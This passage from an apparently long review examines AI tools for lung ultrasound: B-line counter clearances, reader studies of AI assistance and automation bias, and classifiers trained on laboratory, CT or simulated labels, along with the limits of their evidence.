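The FDA may have seen figures that the companies left out of these summaries. Butterfly used a large test set of 6,000 clips from 253 sites and ran a separate clinical evaluation of 99 people. But without the intraclass correlation, a doctor can't tell how closely the counter matched the annotators or how closely the annotators matched each other.

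Butterfly named Philips's 2021 counter and GE's Venue scanner among the devices for comparison. Philips supported its counter with bench testing only, according to the record republished by Innolitics. The Venue's 2017 summary, published by the FDA, mentions "new automated features" without describing them, and GE did not have to provide clinical studies. A later Venue clearance lists Auto B-Lines among the scanner's tools and again required no clinical data, according to Innolitics.

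Philips reported in 2023 that it had tested the new version on 416 clips from 157 people with shortness of breath, according to the record from Innolitics. The company derived the required 0.746 from a pilot study of how well clinicians agreed. This is a sensible way to test whether software performs like a clinician, but the requirement becomes easier to meet when clinicians agree less.

Such a requirement can be low, as it was for a newer Philips tool that judges image quality and whether the pleural line looks irregular. According to the FDA summary, the lower confidence limit of an adjusted kappa had to be at least 0.35, a threshold Philips based on published agreement between experts. For a yes-or-no question, this kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so 0.35 corresponds to agreement on 67.5% of clips. The two New York experts, whose disagreement was the argument for an automatic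 counter, agreed on 70%. A program that agreed with its reference standard 70% of the time would therefore pass if the test set were large enough. Philips's tool did considerably better, with raw agreement of 86% for the pleural line and 88% for image quality.

BlineSlide's manufacturer excluded 25 clips, or 2.4% of the total, on which the experts could not reach a consensus, and attributed the disagreement to poor image quality. Experts disagreed far more often in the Boston labelling study, where all six gave the same answer on only about half of the test clips. The FDA (2025) does not say in its summary whether BlineSlide's experts first answered independently, so the 2.4% may not reflect how often they initially disagreed.

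### Different rules for merged B-lines

Accurate counters can disagree when B-lines merge, because "the number of B-lines" then has no single definition. This could happen, for example, when merged B-lines cover 60% of the pleural line at one chest position and the other positions are clear.

| Counting rule | Result for that position |
|---|---|
| GE's Auto B-line | Five or more |
| Butterfly | A number based on the share of the rib space filled |
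| Philips Lumify, 2023 version | "Merged", with no count |
| Observers in the Croatian study | One |

The GE rule comes from *B-line quantification*, a study of beginners who used the tool. *Automatic approach for B-lines detection in lung ultrasound images* (Bottino, Botrugno and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on an expert's marks. The expert counted merged lines as one if they could not be separated at the pleural line, as in the Croatian rule. At the New York clinic's cutoff of three, this patient would be positive under GE's rule and negative under the Croatian one.

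## Clinicians reading scans with and without AI help

The B-line counters replace the reader's count with their own, but other programs leave the final answer to the clinician. In *AI Enhances Lung Ultrasound Interpretation Across Clinicians with Varying Expertise Levels*, Seyed Bolouri and colleagues (2025) tested one such program, Exo Lung AI, with 14 clinicians who read the same 374 clips with and without it. The program made their readings more accurate and more alike, but the published results do not show how the clinicians did on the clips it got wrong.

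### Fourteen readers, two sessions

The clips came from six centres in the United States and Canada and from three makes of scanner. All showed the same area, low on the side and back of the chest, where doctors look for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and consolidation. The researchers counted collapsed lung as consolidation. They removed poor-quality scans and balanced the set so that 185 clips were positive and 189 negative for each finding.

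Readers scored the likelihood of each finding from 0 to 100. They all read the clips first without the program, then again four weeks later with boxes the program had drawn around any effusion or consolidation it found. The program classifies a clip as positive if at least one frame contains a finding in an anatomically plausible place.

The two experts who labelled the clips and the third who broke ties each had at least ten years' experience and had reviewed more than 5,000 lung scans. They saw only the ultrasound, with no CT or X-ray, so a "correct" answer here is one that matches their labels.

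| | Without AI | With AI | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion: sensitivity | 77.3% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| Effusion: specificity | 91.7% | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| Effusion: Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 | 0.77 | |
| Consolidation: sensitivity | 70.7% | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Consolidation: specificity | 85.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| Consolidation: Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 | 0.76 | |

The gains in sensitivity were statistically significant, but those in specificity were not. To calculate kappa, the researchers treated any score above 50 as a "yes".

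Because all the readers started without the program, practice or memory may account for some of the improvement. The Berlin readers also agreed better on consolidations after several viewings without feedback. Practice alone is unlikely to raise kappa from 0.43 to 0.76, but having half the readers start with the program would have separated its effect from those of practice and memory.

Five of the eight authors work for the program's maker, Exo Imaging, and two others hold equity in it. The company also supplied the software and paid the publication costs.

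### Who gained most

The two novices were medical students with some exposure to lung ultrasound. Seven readers were residents or physicians who used it in practice, and five were experts with fellowship training or board certification. The AUCs without AI in this table are estimates from the published gains. The experts' gain of about one point was calculated from the average for all 14 readers.

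| Readers | Effusion, without AI | Effusion, with AI | Consolidation, without AI | Consolidation, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 novices | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 7 experienced | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 5 experts | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With the software's boxes on the screen, two students recognised consolidation about as well as fellowship-trained physicians. They were presumably relying on the boxes, since they are unlikely to have learned that much in four weeks. A peer reviewer of *AI Enhances Lung Ultrasound Interpretation Across Clinicians with Varying Expertise Levels* asked whether the software rather than the readers had made the findings.

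On consolidation, readers were right about 89% of the time with the program's help, while the program alone was right about 96% of the time, so the readers must have overruled it on many clips where it was correct. AUC did not improve for one reader on effusion and for three on consolidation.

### Two ways to reach agreement

AI assistance can raise agreement between readers by helping each of them find the right answer, or by drawing them all towards the AI's output, whether or not it is correct.

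Suppose ten readers answer a yes-or-no question about 100 clips, and on every clip eight are right and two are wrong. Of the 45 pairs of readers, 28 agree on the right answer and one agrees on the wrong one, so agreement is 29/45, or 64%. The readers then get a tool that is wrong on ten of the clips. On each of the other 90, one of the two mistaken readers switches to the right answer after using the tool. Nine readers are now right and one is wrong, so 36 of the 45 pairs agree, and agreement on those clips rises to 80%.

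On the remaining ten clips, the result depends on how the readers use the tool. If they check its answer against the image and reject it when it doesn't fit, eight readings are still right. If they tend to follow it, perhaps nine readings repeat its wrong answer and only one is right.

| | Readers who are right | Pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 64% |
| Tool right (90 clips) | 90% | 80% |
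| Tool wrong (10 clips), readers check it | 80% | 64% |
| Tool wrong (10 clips), readers follow it | 10% | 80% |
| All 100 clips, readers check it | 89% | 78% |
| All 100 clips, readers follow it | 82% | 80% |

On the clips where the tool is wrong, the followers' agreement rises from 64% to 80% while their accuracy falls from 80% to 10%. Over all 100 clips, the followers agree with each other slightly more than the checkers do, but are right less often. The followers' overall agreement and accuracy are still higher than with no tool, so the tool would look successful in a study that reported only those two figures.

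Following the tool doesn't always raise agreement between readers. If only five of the ten readers adopted the tool's error on a clip, the group would split evenly and pairwise agreement on that clip would fall to 44%.

Second opinions are also much less useful among readers who tend to follow the tool. Without the tool, if one reader is wrong about a clip, a randomly chosen colleague has a one in nine chance of being wrong too. Among readers who tend to follow the tool, that chance is eight in nine on clips the tool gets wrong.

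The result also depends heavily on the tool's error rate. If the tool were wrong on 30 of the 100 clips, the followers would still agree with each other 80% of the time, but they would be right only 66% of the time, compared with 80% on their own. The tool improves their accuracy only if it errs on fewer than one clip in eight.

### What the published kappas imply

For a yes-or-no question, the average error rate and the rate of disagreement are enough to work out how often two readers are wrong together. When two readers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

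share of pairs both wrong = average error rate − (share of pairs who disagree) / 2

In the example, this gives 2.2% without the tool, 0.2% for readers who check it and 8% for readers who follow it.

The same calculation works for Seyed Bolouri and colleagues' results if their sensitivities and specificities use the same cutoff of 50 as their kappas.

| Two readers, same clip | Effusion, without AI | Effusion, with AI | Consolidation, without AI | Consolidation, with AI |
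|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75.1% | 85.4% | 64.4% | 83.3% |
| They disagree | 19.0% | 11.3% | 27.9% | 12.2% |
| Both wrong | 5.9% | 3.3% | 7.7% | 4.5% |

This result favors the program because the additional agreement was on answers that matched the experts', and it was less common than before for both readers in a pair to be wrong.

Readers may still have followed the program. If its published error rates apply to these 374 clips, it was wrong about effusion on roughly 23 of them (6.1%) and about consolidation on roughly 16 (4.4%). If every reader had repeated every effusion error, pairs of readers would both have been wrong on at least 6.1% of clips. They were both wrong on 3.3%, so readers must have rejected some of those errors. For consolidation, pairs were both wrong on 4.5% of clips, so most readers could have repeated most of the program's mistakes.

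Studies of clinicians reading with and without AI help should report separate results for the clips the program got wrong. For those clips, they should give the number of readers who changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and how well readers agreed with each other before and after seeing the program's answer. Averages over all clips can't replace these results, because when the program's error rate is low, the clips it got wrong have little effect on the average.

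Studies in other fields have measured how AI help changes clinicians' answers. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) split 800 assessments by whether the model had been correct. When it was correct, clinicians changed 94 of 536 answers from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, a net gain of 79 correct answers. When it was incorrect, they changed five of 264 from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong, a net loss of 23. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial, reports pathologists' kappas with and without AI, and counts the cases in which a pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's incorrect one.

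### When the program is wrong

A fetal ultrasound study with almost the same design as the Exo study did examine the program's errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had 13 physicians read 750 still images twice, at least 28 days apart. With the program's help, sensitivity rose from 54% to 89%, and agreement, measured with a rank correlation rather than kappa, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The program's answer differed from the reference standard in 12% of cases. Readers accepted the program's answer in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms.

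Those figures overstate how many readers the program misled, because some would have made the same mistake on their own. Without help, readers missed 46% of the abnormal findings. They raised false alarms on only 19% of normal ones, so the 76% figure is harder to explain without the program's influence, although the images it misclassified may have been unusually difficult. At least one author is affiliated with Sonio, which makes the program.

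*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gave radiologists deliberately wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

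These results show how strongly a trusted suggestion can affect even specialists. They can't be used to estimate how often a real product would mislead its users, because an error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than Exo's. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has yet run such an experiment with sonographers during live scanning.

Experience protected readers more against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the program raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, incorrect feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points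 among all participants and by 9.6 among students. Less experienced readers, who gain most from correct help, therefore also seem to be harmed most by incorrect help.

Some readers are more sceptical of a program than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as from a person. The final decisions were still less accurate with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the program raised more false alarms.

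Showing which part of the image a program relied on may help readers catch its errors. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a program wrongly classified a benign lump as malignant. Seven of eight readers thought it had relied on the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. Exo's boxes could likewise help readers spot false alarms, since they can see when a box surrounds the wrong structure. But if the program misses a consolidation, no box appears, and an inexperienced reader may find that reassuring.

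### Assisted reading in a Vietnamese intensive care unit

The studies above used stored images. Nhat, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, also tested assistance at the bedside. They began with a survey in which 276 participants in a Vietnamese training course sorted ten clips into A-lines, B-lines, confluent B-lines, consolidation and effusion. Beginners were right 69% of the time, doctors who used lung ultrasound every day 73%, and experts 95%, though only four participants were experts.

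Next, 57 non-expert clinicians interpreted stored clips, first without the program and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 83%. It fell only for separate B-lines, from 63% to 59%. The program could show both "B-lines" and "confluent B-lines" for the same clip, with different degrees of certainty, and the clinician had to choose between them. Nhat and colleagues think this caused the drop. The expert panels had also disagreed on this distinction, and the non-expert clinicians were poorly placed to resolve it.

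For the bedside test, 14 of these clinicians scanned seven patients with dengue shock, a severe complication of dengue fever. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to scan with or without the program, and compared their answers with an expert's. Accuracy was 93% on 168 clips with the program and 68% on 144 clips without it. For confluent B-lines, accuracy was 92% with the program and 6% without it.

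These differences are very large, but all 312 clips came from seven patients. Only two clips showed separate B-lines, too few to test whether the earlier problem had gone away. The study also reports no measure of agreement between the clinicians and gives no separate results for the clips the program got wrong.

With the program, clinicians took a median of 5.0 seconds to interpret a clip, down from 12.1, and their median confidence rose from 3 to 4 on a four-point scale. Higher confidence helps only when the interpretation is correct. Faster reading helps in an overstretched unit, but the clips were four seconds long, so clinicians using the program are unlikely to have watched many of them twice.

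### Bedside trials since 2025

Most of the more recent bedside trials have not tested assisted reading of lung ultrasound. The Lung Guidance trial tested image quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Pneumothorax Detection Via Novice-Acquired Ultrasound* (Cote, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested a program's reading of clips that novices recorded after patients had a chest tube removed, but not whether the program changes a clinician's reading.

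Two trials studied heart ultrasound. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, 38 residents at Stanford were randomly assigned a handheld scanner with or without AI guidance for two weeks. *The effect of AI-assisted bedside echocardiography on inpatient care* (2026) examined clinical decisions, which are closer to what matters for patients, before and after an AI-assisted scanner was introduced.

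*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a planned trial that would be a useful model for lung ultrasound. It has a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of doctors switch from usual practice to AI help at different times. The researchers will compare general practitioners' accuracy with and without help, using a consensus of radiologists as the reference standard. If they also record each doctor's answer before the program's appears, they could count how often doctors change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the program's.

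*Multimodal Diagnostic Ultrasound for Congestion, Perfusion, and Ultrafiltration Tolerance in Maintenance Hemodialysis*, a review about dialysis patients, reports that there are no prospective data on clinical outcomes with AI-assisted lung ultrasound. It describes the method as an enabling technology rather than an established tool for managing treatment.

### Where there is no expert to ask

The case for assistance is strongest in hospitals without experienced readers. Even the large teaching hospital in Ho Chi Minh City where Nhat and colleagues ran their bedside test had no lung ultrasound experts. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted POCUS* (2026), an editorial in POCUS Journal, Kapoor, Wallach and colleagues argue that AI could let clinicians in low- and middle-income countries use point-of-care ultrasound when they otherwise could not, because learning the technique takes months to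 years and there are too few teachers.

In such a hospital, assisted readers should be compared with the beginners who would otherwise read alone, and by that standard it is acceptable for them to follow the AI to some extent. A novice who copied all of Exo's answers would have done much better on the 374 clips than the study's novices did unaided.

This holds only if the program is as accurate in the new hospital as it was in testing. Exo's specificity for effusion was 94% on clips from the United States and 83% on clips from Canada, and the severity classifiers tested in Italy did much worse on one scanner than on others. A hospital without experts is unlikely to notice a drop in accuracy, because its readers may still agree with one another.

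Kapoor and colleagues expect automation to improve agreement between observers, but they caution that the quality of decisions after a scan depends on the operator's skill. They add that AI's challenges and limitations need attention before it is widely adopted. *Education and training models for point-of-care ultrasound in perioperative medicine* warns that learners may accept a program's suggestions without understanding image quality or the patient's situation. It recommends using AI to support expert supervision, not to replace it. The clinicians in Ho Chi Minh City seem to have wanted the same, since ten of the 14 said they would like an expert to re-evaluate their assisted readings.

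A remote expert could check for errors without reading every clip if clinicians recorded their own answer before seeing the program's. Suppose a clinician is right on 80% of clips and the program on 90%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 26 of every 100 clips, which the expert would read, and both would be wrong on only two. In practice, their errors would overlap more, so the expert should also check a random sample of the clips they agree on.

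## Classifiers trained on laboratory tests, CT or simulated lungs instead of readers' opinions

To keep a classifier from learning readers' habits, some researchers take its labels from laboratory tests or CT scans, or simulate ultrasound of lungs whose air content they have set. A network trained on sputum test results, for example, predicts whether the patient has tuberculosis rather than how a reader would label the clip.

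### A sputum test as the label

In *Wrong Organ, Right Physics*, Geldenhuys, Jansen van Vüren and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on ULTR-AI, a dataset from a specialist tuberculosis hospital in Benin. It contains 13,458 still images from 502 patients with respiratory symptoms, recorded at 14 chest positions with one type of handheld probe. The label came from a sputum test for the tuberculosis bacterium or, failing that, from a clinical diagnosis. Of the 224 positive patients, 192 had bacteriological confirmation. Clinicians diagnosed the other 32 (14%) from symptoms, imaging and the later course of the illness, so those labels still depend on human judgement.

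Each patient has one label but typically 28 images, and many of those images may look normal. Geldenhuys and colleagues show two images from the same position at the top of the chest, both from patients with tuberculosis. One shows consolidation and the other looks like healthy, air-filled lung. Training on single images would mean labelling both "tuberculosis".

The classifiers avoid this with multiple-instance learning, which treats all of a patient's images as one example. A network converts each image into a list of numbers that describes it, and the program adds numbers for the chest position. A smaller network then gives each image a relevance score, s. In the standard version, the weight of image k is

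weight = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

so the weights of all n images add up to 1. The program takes the weighted average of the lists and converts it into a probability of tuberculosis. The loss compares only this probability with the patient's label, and training adjusts the scores along with the rest.

Suppose two of 28 images show consolidation. In a plain average, they would count for 7% of the result. If the network learns to score them 3 and the others 0, they count for 61%. The network can learn these scores without anyone marking the consolidation, but no one has checked whether the highly weighted images are the ones a doctor would pick.

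In *How well do routinely collected demographic and clinical variables aid point-of-care lung*, Jansen van Vüren, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2026) compared the images with information that clinics routinely collect. They tested the classifiers on 101 patients whose data were not used in training.

| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound images | 0.91 | 0.86–0.96 |
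| Clinical data without images | 0.89 | 0.83–0.96 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.91–0.99 |

The combined classifier detected tuberculosis in 93% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 76% of the others. The World Health Organization asks for at least 90% and 60%, respectively, from the first test in a two-step screening programme. However, the gain over images alone was not statistically significant (P = 0.10), and a questionnaire with a few simple measurements and finger-prick tests did almost as well as the ultrasound.

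Geldenhuys and colleagues compared 17 networks for describing the images and found the differences too small to measure with so few patients. When they set the cutoff to detect 90% of tuberculosis cases, the network with the highest specificity correctly identified 79% of the patients without tuberculosis, but the 95% confidence interval was 27% to 92%. They conclude that the number of labelled patients is the limiting factor.

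Labels from diagnostic tests take more work to collect than labels from readers. ULTR-AI has thousands of images but only about 500 labels, and each label required another patient and a diagnostic work-up. In the Boston crowdsourcing study, an expert labelled 393 clips in less than two hours.

A classifier trained on a diagnosis can also use anything in the image that goes with the disease. The Benin team scanned every patient with the same type of probe under the same protocol, so the network couldn't identify tuberculosis by the scanner. It might still have used the chest wall, because an ultrasound image shows how much fat and muscle lies above the pleural line, and body mass index was the most informative clinical variable. A network that partly detects thin patients would do well in Benin but worse where people are thin for other reasons. It would also repeat information that doctors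 can get by weighing the patient. Researchers could check for this by masking the chest wall or by testing the classifier among patients of similar build.

### What a PCR label added in Maastricht

In *COVID-BLUeS*, Wiedemann, de Korte-de Boer and colleagues (2025) used a PCR test for the coronavirus. They recruited 63 patients with suspected COVID-19 at a Dutch emergency department in early 2021, of whom 33 tested positive. Doctors recorded three-second clips at six chest positions with one type of scanner, giving 371 usable clips. Two fourth-year medical students with experience as ultrasound tutors divided the clips between them and graded severity without knowing the test results.

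The students' grades did not differ between infected and uninfected patients (P = 0.89), but they could still have been right. Of the 30 patients with a negative PCR, 20 had another lung disease, including four with pneumonia from other causes. These 20 could have had many B-lines and still been correctly labelled negative for the virus.

| Method | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Rule based on the students' labels: B-lines in at least four clips | 65% |
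| Published COVID-19 network, not retrained | 65% |
| The same network retrained on the PCR results | 73% |
| Network that outlines artefacts, plus a simple classifier trained on the PCR results | 79% |
| Symptoms and other clinical data, no images | 63% |
| Clinical data and blood tests, no images | 84% |
| Best network with images and clinical data | 83% |
| Best network with images, clinical data and blood tests | 80% |

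The evidence is weaker than Wiedemann and colleagues suggest when they write that the best models outperform human experts by a large margin. The students never tried to diagnose COVID-19, and the 65% comes from a rule that the researchers later applied to the students' labels. The difference between 65% and 79% is only about nine patients, and the researchers tested 11 trained image classifiers on the same 63 people, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

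The 79% figure still depended partly on readers' opinions, because the outlining network had learned from about 1,000 frames that people had marked by hand. Only the last step, which turned the outlined areas into a diagnosis, learned from the PCR results.

No program given the images beat the one that used only clinical data and blood tests. Wiedemann and colleagues note that earlier studies had left out this comparison. On this evidence, a hospital that already has the blood results would gain nothing from using the classifier to test for COVID-19, though a doctor might still want the scan to judge how badly the lungs are affected.

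The output of a classifier trained on diagnoses also depends on how common each disease was among its training patients. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with a certain pattern of B-lines have COVID-19 and the other 40 have heart failure. The network learns to output 0.6 for that pattern, the share of patients with COVID-19. If the epidemic fades and only 5 of 100 such patients have COVID-19, the output stays at 0.6. A B-line count doesn't have this problem, because the number of B-lines in an image doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

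### CT scans also need readers

CT shows the lung itself and can be used to check what ultrasound artefacts mean, but a person usually has to interpret the CT scan too. In the Belgian study of rheumatoid arthritis, Vermant and colleagues had two specialist radiologists sort each patient's CT scans into four categories, from no abnormality to established disease of the lung tissue. Their kappa was 0.634 for the first scan, 0.538 for the follow-up a year or more later, and 0.683 for whether the abnormalities had changed. The two ultrasound examiners, who had trained through the same European society, reached 0.94 on whether a clip contained B-lines.

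These numbers don't show that ultrasound is the more reliable method. The ultrasound examiners chose between two answers about a three-second clip, while the radiologists chose among four categories for a whole chest. When the ultrasound examiners had to give the exact number of B-lines, their kappa fell to 0.69, close to the radiologists' agreement on change. Most patients also had normal lungs, which can lower kappa, but the researchers used squared weights for the CT scores, which usually raise it.

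Vermant and colleagues combined two radiologists' CT scores into a single result for each patient. They averaged the scores if both radiologists saw a change in the same direction, and asked a third radiologist if the two disagreed about the direction. A classifier trained on these results would still learn from a small expert panel, as one trained on ultrasound readings does, though the panel would be different.

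CT and ultrasound results sometimes conflicted. In one patient, the radiologists judged the disease much worse on CT although the B-line count had fallen from 137 to 89. In another, the CT was stable while the count rose from 27 to 35. The B-line count at the start and its change over time predicted worsening on CT with an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.64–0.92). A network trained on CT labels might learn to use features more informative than B-lines, but 25 patients with worsening disease are too few to train one.

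CT is a better source of labels for simpler questions, such as whether a patient has a pneumothorax. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Lung Ultrasound for Pneumothorax* (Dal and Akyol, 2025) used CT scans taken in the 24 hours before the ultrasound to label 23 patients as having a pneumothorax and 23 as not having one. This avoids treating missing lung sliding as a pneumothorax, the substitution that Ishikawa examined. However, CT may show air in a part of the chest that the probe never covered. Dal and Akyol had some protection against this, because a surgeon drained air at the scanned spot in patients who needed drainage.

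Even with good labels, accuracy was inflated when networks were tested on patients who were also in the training set. One network classified 99.1% of frames correctly when the researchers divided the frames at random, so that the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. When they kept each patient's frames in only one set, the same network reached 87.5% and the best network reached 90%. Wiedemann and colleagues saw a similar effect, with an accuracy of 98% when frames from the same clip could appear in both sets.

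Even the 90% is very uncertain. The test set had ten patients with 12 frames each, and the best network got 12 frames wrong. All 12 showed a pneumothorax patient, and they could all have come from the same one. Two other classifiers that used whole videos also scored 90%, or nine patients out of ten, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to nearly 100%.

It is also unclear what the networks recognised. They did better on still images of the pleural line than on M-mode traces, which record movement over time. A still image can't show whether the lung slides, so the networks must have used something else. They may have used the absence of B-lines, which is a legitimate sign of pneumothorax. But the surgeon was looking for a place to insert a drain in the patients with a pneumothorax and may have recorded their scans slightly differently, in which case the networks could have learned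 that difference instead.

### Learning from simulated sound

Researchers decide how much air a simulated lung contains, so they can label its images without a reader or a test. Wang, Ostras and colleagues (2025), in *Ultrasound Lung Aeration Map via Physics-Aware Neural Operators*, used such simulations to train Luna, a network that maps air and tissue just below the lung's surface.

They first built virtual chests. The chest wall came from photographs of cross-sections of a human body, which they divided into fat, muscle and connective tissue. The lung came from microscope images of healthy pig lungs, in which they marked every pixel as air or not air. To imitate fluid buildup, they randomly converted air pixels next to tissue into non-air pixels until the lung reached a chosen air content between 10% and 90%. Counting the remaining air pixels gives the lung's exact air content.

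A program then calculated how sound travels through each chest. In simplified form, it solves two equations:

ρ ∂v/∂t = −∇p

β ∂p/∂t = −∇·v

Here p is the pressure, v the velocity of the vibrating tissue, ρ its density and β its compressibility. The first equation describes how tissue accelerates from high pressure towards low pressure, and the second how pressure rises where tissue is being squeezed together. The program applies both at points 0.025 mm apart, in steps of eight billionths of a second, and adds effects such as the energy sound loses as it travels. It treats air as a region that sound can't enter. For each virtual scan, it sends 128 pulses and records the echoes that return to the probe. Each scan took up to six hours to compute.

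Wang and colleagues produced 14,500 pairs of echoes and air maps and used 10,150 of them to train Luna. Luna's loss combines the error at each pixel of the map with the error in the total share of air. On simulated scans not used in training, Luna's average error in the share of air was 5.2 percentage points.

Luna's input is the raw echo signal, before the scanner turns it into a picture. This removes one of the sources of variation described earlier, the amplification applied at different depths. The researchers show that changing this setting made B-lines appear on the screen for one lung sample, although the echoes were the same. Whether Luna works with another probe is unknown, because the simulations and the real scans all used the same probe model.

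### Testing the air map on pig lungs

For the real scans, the researchers placed fresh pig lungs in a water tank under a piece of body wall and added salt water to some of them to imitate disease. They adjusted Luna with 18 scans and tested it on 103 others. The average error was 9.4 percentage points and the largest was 20.3. Luna would therefore typically estimate the air content of a lung with 50% air at about 40% or 60%.

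To measure a lobe's true air content, the researchers measured its volume, removed the air in a vacuum chamber and measured the volume again. A lobe that shrank from 200 ml to 90 ml was 55% air. Removing the air damages the tissue, so they scanned one lobe of the left lung and measured the others. The "true" value for a scan is therefore the air content of neighbouring lobes. Some of Luna's apparent error may come from real differences between the scanned lobe and its neighbours, and these differences could also hide other errors.

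The map also covers a depth of only 2.6 wavelengths, or about 0.8 mm at the probe's frequency of 5.2 MHz. This depth is reasonable because B-lines arise there, but the test compared this thin layer with the air content of whole lobes. The two may match when salt water is spread fairly evenly, but they might not in a patient with patchy pneumonia.

Wang and colleagues say that Luna outperforms the current lung ultrasound score because the score's four-grade scale is coarse, but they do not compare Luna with readers who graded the same scans. If a perfect reader sorted evenly distributed lungs into four equal bands of air content and reported the middle of each band, the average error would be 6.25 percentage points. A coarse scale alone therefore doesn't make readers less accurate than Luna, although real readers do worse than this and their grades aren't meant as percentages.

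The training data contained healthy pig lungs with added fluid but no scarred or infected human tissue. Nobody has tested Luna on a living person, whose lungs move with every breath, or shown that its maps help with diagnosis. The 121 real scans came from only 12 pigs, so the result would be too favourable if scans from the same animal appeared in both the adjustment and test sets.

Researchers can also train classifiers on physical models, where they know in advance whether free air is present. Dal and Akyol report that Boice and colleagues built an artificial chest with and without a layer of free air, and trained a pneumothorax classifier on scans of it. The classifier was right on about 82% of scans from real pigs, and on 93.6% after the researchers varied the brightness and contrast of the training images. The gain shows how much ordinary differences in image appearance can affect a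 network trained on artificial lungs.

### Tests have blind spots too

Laboratory tests can also be wrong, and their errors can affect a classifier much as readers' errors do. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have tuberculosis and the sputum test misses five of them. A perfect classifier would call those five positive, but researchers would count them as false positives among the 55 patients who tested negative. The classifier's measured specificity would be 91% instead of 100%.

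Like readers' random errors, a test's random misses average out in training if there are enough patients. But if most of the missed cases are early disease, the network learns to miss early disease too. Adding clinical diagnoses, as in Benin, corrects some of these labels, but makes them depend again on the judgement of doctors who have seen the patient's images.

### Artefacts and oxygen levels

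Measurements that don't depend on readers are also useful for checking a classifier that learned from readers. In *Artificial Intelligence Neural Network Consistently Interprets Lung Ultrasound Artifacts in Hospitalized Patients*, Fox, Gare and colleagues (2023) trained a network on clips from 142 patients in Louisiana. One of three investigators labelled each clip. They tested the network on 180 clips from another 30 patients. The intraclass correlation between the network and the investigators' median score was 0.73 for A-lines and 0.66 for B-lines. Among the investigators it was 0.75 and 0.71, so the network agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

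The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' oxygenation, measured as blood oxygen saturation divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air. A patient with 95% saturation on ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, has a value of 452, while one who needs 40% oxygen to reach the same saturation has a value of 238. Neither the network's scores nor the investigators' were consistently related to this measure. The network's A-line scores were related to it at three of the six chest positions, and the investigators' at none.

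The network's three positive results are weak evidence. There were 24 comparisons (two artefacts, two kinds of scorer and six positions), of which about one should be significant by chance. Three in one group is more than expected, but the results are not independent because all six positions came from the same 30 patients.

The network's B-line scores did match the density of certain shadows on chest X-rays at five of the six positions. But this check again depended on readers, because three radiologists scored the X-rays. Their intraclass correlation was 0.59 for these shadows and only 0.33 for the denser shadows that appear when fluid or pus fills the air spaces.

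The artefact scores may still have been accurate despite their weak link with oxygenation. Fox and colleagues compared each of a patient's six scanned positions separately with the patient's single oxygen value. One badly affected area may hardly change the oxygen level if the rest of the lung compensates. Some of the patients also had chronic obstructive lung disease, which can lower oxygen levels without producing many B-lines. A fairer test would compare oxygenation with a total score over all six positions, or scan the same patient repeatedly as the need for oxygen changes.
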